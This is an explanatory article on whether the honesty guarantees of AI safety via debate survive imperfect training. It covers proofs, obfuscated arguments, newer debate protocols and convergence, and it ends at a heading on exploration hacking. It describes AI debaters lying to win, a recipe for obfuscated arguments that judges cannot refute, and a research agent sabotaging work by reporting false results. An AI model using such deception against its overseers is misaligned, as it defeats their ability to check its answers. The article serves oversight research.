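# Do the honesty guarantees of AI safety via debate hold when training stops short of equilibrium?

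## What do the proofs about debate promise, and on what condition?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer honestly even when no supervisor could work out or check the answer alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and proved that if both debaters play perfectly, the correct answer wins, even on questions far beyond the judge's ability. Later proofs relax parts of that condition but still assume that the debaters play perfectly or close to it. Real debaters would be trained, and their training may stop before they play that well.

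Debate is meant to address a problem with human feedback. Developers train a model towards outputs that people rate well, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* as supervising a system on a task that the supervisor cannot do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and can judge others that they cannot demonstrate, such as a backflip in a robot's body. An answer is harder to supervise when its flaw is too subtle for any rater to notice. Developers could reward a second AI system for pointing out such flaws, but it may allege flaws that don't exist, which someone then has to catch. In a debate, the two systems keep answering each other until the judge can settle what remains in dispute.

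### The game

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps, and they illustrate it with a question about holidays.

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the question: where should I go on vacation?
2. Each states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, though they are free to give the same answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.
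4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. The rewards are zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Each debate follows one line of argument down to a point the judge can decide, which keeps it short because the debaters don't have to list every consideration for and against Bali. Nobody assigns either debater a false position to defend, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has in effect conceded. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but if both sides always pick their strongest reply, the single path they trace is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who couldn't explain a single move can still learn who is the better Go player by watching one game and counting the score.

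Once training is over, users can stop after step 2, when the model has given its answer, and skip the debate. Whether that answer is honest then depends on what the model learned in training.

Training would use self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself. Some version of gradient descent would make many small adjustments to the model, toward whatever won. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by self-play. A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most against a given opponent. If Bob only ever attacks claims about cost, Alice's best response may be to lie about something else. That pair of strategies is unstable, because Bob would do better by widening his attack. Self-play might end up at an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

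### The theorem

To prove theorems about the debate game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time. If the question has length n, the number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, which rules out exponential growth such as 2ⁿ. Theorists use this limit as a rough line between feasible and infeasible computation. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer unaided.

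The class NP contains the questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is trivial for a computer, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

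PSPACE is a larger family that contains every question a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions about perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go, and about the state of a simulated physical system after exponentially many steps, provided that the state stays small.

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. If the same kind of judge instead checks one answer from a single AI system with no opponent, it can handle only problems in NP.

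The proof is short. With a single debater, the question put to the judge has the form "is there an x that the judge accepts?" An opponent turns it into "is there an x such that, for all replies y, the judge accepts?" Chess problems have the same shape. "White mates in two" means that there is a White move such that, for all Black replies, there is a White move that gives mate. Further turns lengthen the chain:

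∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, H is the judge's program, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". Alice chooses the values for ∃ and Bob chooses the values for ∀. With optimal play, Alice wins if the statement is true, because she has a good reply to anything Bob tries, and Bob wins if it is false, for the same reason. The winner therefore reveals the answer. A standard textbook result shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a chain of quantifiers of polynomial length.

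The proof assumes that the judge has limited time but never makes a mistake, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the first two assumptions in their conclusion. They describe the complexity results as analogies because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

The theorem's usefulness also depends on the unproved belief that P and PSPACE are different classes. If they were the same, the theorem would still be true, but the judge could answer everything without the debaters. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that they differ, because PSPACE contains NP, and that problem was still open in December 2026. Anthropic proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in November, but Fortnow wrote afterwards in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the field still lacks a technique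 for separating the traditional classes. Most theorists expect P and PSPACE to differ, and this is the least worrying of the theorem's conditions.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the problem of counting the primes up to some large limit. With a limit of 16, the correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says seven. She must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in turn, and so on.

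| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the debate to Bob. Apart from that check, the judge has only done small additions. If Alice had said six and split her count truthfully each time, Bob could not have beaten her, so her best opening is the true count.

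Debate reduces only the judge's work, and the reduction grows quickly with the size of the numbers. For numbers up to 1,000 bits long, the debate takes 1,000 rounds, while the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Alice still has to know the counts to answer truthfully, and Bob has to know them to catch her if she lies, which is why both are assumed to have unlimited computing power. Later protocols try to reduce what the honest side must compute.

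The example also shows how much the result depends on Bob's skill. Suppose he picks halves at random, and Alice always confines her lie to one half. A single wrong choice lets her tell the truth from then on, so he must guess right four times in a row to catch her. On average, he does this once in 16 debates, and she wins the other 15 by lying. With numbers up to about a billion, there are 30 rounds, and a random Bob catches her about once in a billion debates. A Bob who picks the right half nine times in ten catches her in about 66% of the four-round debates, but in only about 4% of the 30-round ones.

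Theorem 1 applies to the Bob who never picks wrongly. It describes the outcome of optimal play but does not show how a model that starts out as the random Bob would become the perfect one.

### What the theorem leaves to training

The central claim of the 2018 paper is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers call this an empirical question for any particular setting. If the claim holds, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that some version of gradient descent can find approximate equilibria, and that training is stable around them. They also hope that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures. None of this follows from Theorem 1. In its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI said that self-play had worked well in Go and other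 games, but that there was no theoretical guarantee about how it would perform.

Irving and colleagues give an example of how training could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once both are honest, there are no lies left to refute, and they forget how to do it. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. In the prime-counting debate, for example, when Alice always gives the correct answer, six, Bob loses whichever half he picks, so his reward no longer depends on his skill and training does nothing to preserve it. One remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training, so that debaters keep facing old lies. The first AlphaGo did this, though later versions managed without it. Irving and colleagues warn that a pool is not guaranteed to prevent such cycles.

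The paper separates the question of whether an algorithm can get close to an equilibrium from the question of whether debaters near one are honest. On the second, it expresses the hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not try to mislead, and concedes that this hope is "far from a solid argument". Later work has tried to specify how close to equilibrium is close enough.

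There are reasons to expect training to go better than it does with a random Bob. In self-play, a beginner faces another beginner, and the opposition gets harder only as both improve. Both debaters can run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which keeps them evenly matched, whereas a much stronger Alice might win with lies that Bob could not refute. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims. A debater who does not know the answer can say so and win by showing that the question is too hard to settle, provided that the judge rewards justified ignorance.

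A reward based only on winning or losing could encourage misleading statements, because a debater who is losing has nothing to lose by gambling on one. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores instead, which would give a losing debater a reason to avoid gambles that lower its expected score.

Other worries in the paper concern the judge, and better training would not remove them. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, and nothing Bob says can shift that belief, then the falsehood wins, and perfect training will teach Alice to use it. A judge may also lose track of a long debate, or fail to weigh many pieces of weak evidence against one another when the debate has focused on a single one. In these cases the equilibrium itself is dishonest, and more effective optimisation would make the biased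 judge's problem worse. It would help the forgetful debaters, because their equilibrium is honest and the problem is that training fails to stay there.

The paper's only reported machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named 59.4% of the digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater, each committed to a digit in advance, took turns choosing the six pixels. The debaters were untrained and chose their moves with a tree search, which ran 10,000 trial continuations per move and used the judge to score them. The result is therefore evidence about near-optimal play, not about whether training would find it.

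*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims a debater presents, how it frames them or in what order it presents them. Debaters would therefore still have these choices even if they played perfectly before a perfect judge.

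## Can an honest debater with limited computing power still win?

Theorem 1 assumes a perfect Bob and ignores the computation he would need. In the prime-counting debate he needs the true counts, which no physical computer could work out directly for 1,000-bit numbers. A real Alice is just as limited, but the limit hurts Bob more. Alice can lie by splitting a false total into two plausible halves without knowing the truth, while Bob still has to know which half is wrong.

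Theorists had worried about this for some years. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that it also happens when people debate in ordinary language.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had people play both debaters and argue over physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They recruited judges online and kept those who passed a critical-reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. Some debaters, for instance, used an ambiguous phrase and later settled on whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that phrase. (With AI debaters, a saved copy of the model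 would do the same job.)

Even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong although neither could find the wrong step.

The recipe starts from a false answer. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that the answer follows from it, and then defends each assertion in the same way.

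Formal logic gives an exact version. Let F be the false answer and R a statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater claims (1) R, and (2) that R implies F. "R implies F" is false only when R is true and F is false, so claim 1 is false if R is false, and claim 2 is false if R is true. The opponent would have to know whether R is true to know which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then use another unsettled statement, S, to split R into "S implies R" and "(S implies R) implies R". Splitting a false claim this way always produces one false claim and one true one, while splitting a true claim produces two true ones. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

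Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater denies this by choosing a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. A debater who could reliably tell which claim is false, at this split and every later one, could factor the number.

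They don't believe that this particular example would defeat a real debate. The honest side's argument is a proof that the test works. An honest debater might convince the judge that somebody would have noticed a mistake in that proof, whereas nobody should expect to find a factor by chance. They found no such difference in the physics debates.

The example also assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time, but Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that it needs a quantum computer nobody has built. The public record on ordinary computers is the 896-bit number RSA-896, which an Anthropic researcher factored in September 2026 using Claude and idle graphics chips, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*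 (2026) attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not new mathematics, and on 1 December it estimated that RSA-2048 was about 35 billion times harder to factor. A day later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the cryptography, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If factoring turned out to be easy, this example would no longer illustrate debate, but the logical construction and the physics arguments would not be affected.

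### What the judge sees

An honest argument on a hard question can also be long and depend on every step, so a dishonest opponent can claim there must be an error in it somewhere. The judge then hears the same exchange whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One side says the argument is very probably sound, and the other says it probably contains a mistake but can't say where. Spot checks barely help, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one.

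A rule against long arguments of this kind would exclude honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument for each of two problems, and each already had around 30 steps. At the ends of the branches, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. An expert may feel that an obfuscated argument is a strange way to approach the problem, but Barnes pointed out that this feeling comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

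Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only on problems in the class MA, rather than PSPACE as in Theorem 1. MA is roughly NP with a randomised checker. Its problems have proofs of polynomial length that a polynomial-time checker, allowed to toss coins, can verify with high probability. For these problems, the debaters could write out their entire proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human look for flaws, without any clever debate.

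Longer training would fix this only if it taught Bob to solve the underlying hard problem. Otherwise, the rules of the debate have to change. In the prime-counting debate, the Bob who picks halves at random is a beginner and might improve, but against an obfuscated argument, picking at random may be the best that any Bob with limited computing power can do. Self-play could reach an exact equilibrium among the strategies the debaters can compute, and Alice would still win most of her debates by lying.

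### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, changed the rules by giving up the recursion. The task is now a computation of T steps, some of which call for a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict what a human would say. Only the judge puts questions to real people. In the simplest version:

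1. Alice writes out all T steps.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a human at most one question. If the step is right, Alice's answer stands, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

The honest side always wins this game with work on the order of T log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. Obfuscation does not help Alice, because Bob can redo her steps one at a time until he reaches one that doesn't match.

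Human judgement varies, and a second theorem allows for that. Suppose the task is to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves one out, predicting that three raters in four would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks actual raters and compares. The honest side now wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. The number of ratings depends on K, which measures how far a small shift in human answers can move the final result. It grows as K² and not with T. It is still not small. With the constants printed in the protocol and K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers. (A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

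Two further theorems cover tasks in which Alice both proposes and checks a solution, extending the result to the versions of NP and MA that allow questions to a human. Doubly-efficient debate therefore works up to the limit Barnes and Christiano described. It greatly reduces the judge's work but does not extend debate to questions whose human-checkable argument is too long to write out.

That restriction is serious. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data. A shortcut may be quick, but a version that a human could follow step by step might be about as long as the entire training set. A recursive debate would be much shorter. If the model needs 1,000 steps, and each would take a human 1,000 smaller steps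 to follow, the full argument has a million steps, while a debate that expands only one disputed step has 2,000. However, Bob must then know which of Alice's 1,000 steps to dispute, and she can obfuscate again.

They also explored letting Bob set traps. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors lie, which would expose her if she claimed she could answer such questions. This requires Bob to make up problems that he can solve and that look just like the real ones. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, making such a problem is as hard as solving one, so the idea does not work in general.

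### Prover-estimator debate

A later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is. Alice then has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

At the start, Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A yes or no is then drawn at random, using Bob's probability for yes, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Then the rounds begin. Suppose Alice is defending a claim to which Bob has given a probability of 0.6.

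1. Alice says whether Bob's 0.6 is too high, too low or about right. She says it is too low.
2. She offers four subclaims, for example that four separate tests of the software pass, and the claim counts as established if at least three of them hold.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Say he treats them as independent and gives each 0.9.
4. The protocol compares Bob's new numbers with his old one. Four independent subclaims at 0.9 make it about 95% likely that at least three hold, so Bob has contradicted his own 0.6. Alice named the direction correctly and gains about 0.35 on average, times a weight for the round. Had she said "too high", she would have lost as much.
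5. Alice picks one subclaim, and it becomes the claim for the next round, with Bob's 0.9 attached.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice again gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and in which direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weights grow from round to round, so an estimator who lies early and then switches to the truth loses more at the switch than he gained earlier.

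Alice might obfuscate by defending a false claim with four subclaims that must all hold. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older recursive rules, Bob had to pick one, and he would pick a true one three times in four and lose. Here he answers that exactly one of the four is false and that each is equally likely to be false. That gives the main claim a probability of zero, which matches his earlier answer, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. It also gives each subclaim a probability of 3/4. If Alice picks one and says that 3/4 is too low, she gains 1/4 when the subclaim is true (three times in four) and loses 3/4 when it is false (once in four), so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says that 3/4 is too high.

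Alice could benefit if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw lay. Irving acknowledged this in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version. The protocol needs two models with similar knowledge, and a much stronger prover could steer the debate with arguments that the estimator couldn't resist. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that equal ability is a realistic assumption.

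### The two guarantees

The main theorem of the revised paper uses five quantities. The last column gives values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | subclaims in each round | 4 |
| d | depth of the recursion | 5 |
| ρ | stability: how much errors about subclaims can grow in the conclusion | 2 |
| n | length of the question, in bits | any |
| η | slack allowed in the soundness bound | 1/640 |

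Completeness is the guarantee for an honest prover. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does and however much computing power he has. In the example, this minimum is 1/64. The theorem allows the guarantee to fail on a small fraction of questions.

Soundness limits a dishonest prover. For every prover there is an estimator who holds her average reward to at most

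P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P[correct] is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly. This holds even if her subclaims are obfuscated and her argument is unstable. The estimator is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), and each of its components may consult the prover. That access is how the theorem expresses the idea that Bob knows what Alice knows.

Stability, measured by ρ, means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose all four software tests actually pass. If the conclusion needs only three passes, it fails only when at least two subclaims are wrong, so ρ is 2. If it needs all four, one error is enough, and ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would require being wrong about a quarter of the favourable studies,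 so ρ is again 4, however many studies there are.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, based this definition on conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is, given the truth of earlier ones), which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper for its revision, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

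Some condition of this kind may be hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues use only one debater, and one of their two approaches works only if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can handle every computation that relies on outside judgements, because when the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all. With two debaters, doubly-efficient debate can handle unstable arguments when human answers are fixed, but Alice has to write everything out. Whether a recursive debate could work without stability is an open question.

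### How large the reward gap is

Training depends on the reward gap, the difference in expected reward between honest and dishonest play. In the older recursive debate, a Bob who cannot find the flaw can still choose subclaims at random. With four subclaims and five rounds, he reaches the flaw in one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average, so the gap is 1/1,024. The new protocol has a gap on the order of 1/ρ^d, or about 1/32 for ρ = 2 and the same five rounds. Training would need tens of debates instead of about a thousand to get a useful signal.

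The improvement comes entirely from stability. If an argument needs all four subclaims to hold at every level, ρ = 4 and the gap is again 1/1,024.

The larger gap requires a larger estimator. Bob must give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and the size of his circuit includes the factor 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for q = 4. With ten subclaims it would be about a billion, so q has to stay small. The slack η increases the circuit's size further. A prover who is wrong on one question in ten has a ceiling only a tenth lower than the honest prover's 1/64. That is a difference of 1/640, and η must be smaller than this for the difference to be detectable. Even at η = 1/640, the formula gives about 170 billion times n, before any constant factor. This is an upper bound from a proof, and a trained network might need far less.

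The proof also leaves open how to train Bob. It shows that a reasonably small Bob exists by constructing him with gradient descent, starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so nobody can run this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. Ordinary training would have to find Bob some other way.

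### Does this solve the problem of obfuscation?

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She called the paper's title a bit misleading. She read the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition lets errors grow somewhat, but for an argument that needs every step, debate still does no better than random checking.

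Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is needed "for usefulness, but not for safety", and the revised paper repeats the point. If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones. That makes debate less useful, but it does not benefit a dishonest prover. Barnes had never disputed this. She thought one could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard problem was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones.

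The protocol makes partial progress on that problem. It can reward an honest argument that rests on several lines of evidence, even when the whole argument is too long to write out. Barnes does not think it solves the examples from 2020, though she allows that the honest debaters in those experiments may have used poor tactics and could have drawn on more independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Neither method would help with knowledge that has no human-readable argument behind it. Barnes's example, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation.

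## How close to equilibrium must training get, and what could stop it?

Completeness and soundness each match one debater against the best possible opponent, but training is unlikely to make either debater the best possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem that states how far from equilibrium a trained pair can be while Alice's answers are still mostly correct.

### The tolerance

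The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice, the prover, commits because the proof can construct a good strategy for Bob, the estimator, only by testing his probabilities against a fixed Alice. If Alice changes strategy, her gain is measured after Bob responds, whereas in a Nash equilibrium his strategy would be held fixed. At an α-approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than α by changing strategy.

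Theorem 6.2 states that if

α < ε/ρ^(d+1)

then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at every such equilibrium. As before, ρ measures stability and d is the depth of the recursion. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.02. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the table assumes a depth of five.

| | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prover's minimum reward | 0.0156 | 0.00024 |
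| Most that either player may still be able to gain | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| Debates needed to measure an average reward that finely | about 100,000 | about 400 million |

The last row illustrates how many debates it would take to bring the standard error down to α if rewards varied from debate to debate with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tolerance is always 2% of the honest prover's reward, so both shrink by a factor of ρ with each extra level of recursion. The noise in individual debates may not shrink with them.

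The theorem also needs almost every question to have a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer. With ρ = 2, at most 0.03% of questions may lack a stable argument, and at most 0.03% may have subclaims she can't answer. The limit is this strict because an honest Alice could lose a whole point on a single bad question, and that is 64 times what she normally earns. With ρ = 4, the limit is about five questions in a million, and it is hard to see how a developer could show that a realistic set of questions meets it.

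### A check that depends only on Bob

One useful consequence of the theory needs neither stability nor a fully trained Alice. Let V be Alice's average reward. Soundness says that the best Bob would hold her to P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is the slack in the bound. If the actual Bob is within α of that best response, she earns at most α more:

V ≤ P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η + α

This inequality is a step in the proof of Theorem 6.2. Rearranging it gives a minimum accuracy:

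P[correct] ≥ (V − η − α) · ρ^(d+1)

Suppose that ρ = 2 and d = 5, that Alice earns 0.0150 on average, and that η and α add up to 0.0003. Then she answers at least 0.0147 × 64, or 94%, of the questions correctly. This bound holds even if she has better strategies that she never found. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly write that developers can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded. A low payoff is harder to interpret, because Alice may be lying, she may be honest but badly trained, or her honest arguments may be unstable.

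Alice's average reward is a reliable check on her accuracy only if Bob is well trained, because it rises both when she answers more questions correctly and when Bob plays badly. If Bob could still gain 0.01, the same average reward of 0.0150 guarantees only 30% accuracy, and if he could gain 0.015, it guarantees nothing.

Nobody can measure α directly, because it compares Bob with the best estimator of the permitted size, and nobody knows how to find that estimator. Training Bob for longer gives a lower bound on α. If he gains 0.002, he was at least 0.002 short of his best response. If he gains nothing, he may be close to his best response, or his training may be stuck.

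### Going round in circles

Training can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a game with one obvious solution. Let x be how much more Alice lies than she would at equilibrium, and let y be how much more credulous Bob is than he would be there. Alice's payoff is xy, and Bob's is −xy. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. With gradient steps of 0.1, both players update at once:

x ← x + 0.1y
y ← y − 0.1x

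When Bob is too credulous, Alice learns to lie more. Her lies make him more suspicious, his suspicion makes her more honest, and her honesty makes him credulous again. Each training step multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, so after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far away as when they started. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. This is a simplified version of the cycle of lying and forgetting in the first debate paper.

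The average of their play is much closer to the solution. If the pair starts at x = 1, y = 0, after 100 steps the current strategies are 1.64 from the solution, but the average of all 100 earlier pairs is about 0.26 away. Many guarantees about learning in games concern this kind of average. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies them to debate using regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single fixed choice would have earned over the same rounds. If both players keep their regret low, the record of their play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weak kind of equilibrium in which neither player could do better by settling on one fixed action in advance. In a zero-sum game, each player's average strategy is then close to an ordinary equilibrium strategy.

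None of this guarantees anything about the final model from training, which is normally the one a developer would deploy. A developer could instead save many versions and pick one at random for each question. The pool of old opponents suggested in 2018 is a partial step in this direction, because each debater then has to perform well against earlier versions of its opponent as well as the latest one.

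Debate is also a very large game, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements if each statement is 1,000 bits long. The regret bound in the 2023 paper grows only with the logarithm of that number, but bringing average regret down to 0.0003 would still take about 7 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. The bound also assumes an oracle that finds the best reply to all the opponent's past moves, after random noise is added to the payoffs. Without the noise, even a perfect oracle is not enough in general, because regret can grow with the square root of the number of statements. A language model can at best approximate such an oracle.

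Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. This works well in the toy game. Suppose y must stay between −1 and 1, and Bob finds his best response before each of Alice's steps. When x is positive, he plays −1, so Alice gains by lying less, and when x is negative, he plays 1, so she gains by lying more. Starting from x = 1, she reaches 0 in ten steps and then stays within 0.1 of it. Bob keeps jumping between extremes, but the users rely on Alice's answers. However, Bob's best response is trivial to find in the toy game and hard to find in a real debate.

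In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) doubt that this kind of training will converge. They trained small language models, updating the estimator five times as often as the prover, but the models did not learn to play well. They attribute this to a feedback loop. A weak prover breaks claims into subclaims that have little to do with them, which makes the judge's verdicts noisy. An estimator that learns from noisy verdicts gives poor probabilities, so the prover gets little useful signal about how to improve. They conclude that gradient-based training may not be able to learn an equilibrium, even one with the right incentives.

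They call the problem structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiments don't establish that. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they trained the estimator to match the verdicts rather than to win the zero-sum game that the theorem describes. They say their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. The same feedback loop could improve training for a model that starts out able to write coherent subclaims, since cleaner verdicts would train a better estimator.

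### An argument for convergence

The most detailed attempt to argue that training would succeed is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The sketch depends on the claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither model could gain much from any change to its weights, however large. The paper breaks that claim into three parts.

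The first requirement is a proof that some pair of debaters with realistic computing power is at equilibrium. For prover-estimator debate, the proof must show that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. The soundness theorem shows that such a Bob exists but gives no feasible way to find him. Buhl and colleagues listed this gap as an open problem in 2025, and the 2026 revision of the protocol leaves it open.

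Training must also have reached a local equilibrium, where neither model gains from a small change to itself. The proposed evidence is that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. This is weak evidence, because progress can also stall far from any equilibrium. In the older prime-counting debate with 30 rounds, if Bob improves from picking the right half 50% of the time to 51%, he wins less than one extra debate in a billion. His training curve would look flat even though he had hardly begun to learn. The larger reward gap in prover-estimator debate should make such plateaus less common, at least for stable arguments.

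Finally, the local equilibrium must be close to a global one. Suppose Bob could expose Alice's lies by writing computer-checked proofs. An almost correct proof fails the check and earns him nothing, so no small change helps him, and he may never make the large change he needs. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against bad local optima, though they hope learning theory might provide some.

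Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence that a global equilibrium is feasible to find. Algorithms can solve a Stackelberg game in linear time if the whole game fits in a table of strategies and payoffs, but debate doesn't fit in such a table. They add that training may be particularly demanding for debate, because turning a model's intuitive knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require enormous argument trees. In 2025, they concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument this way.

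### Exploration hacking

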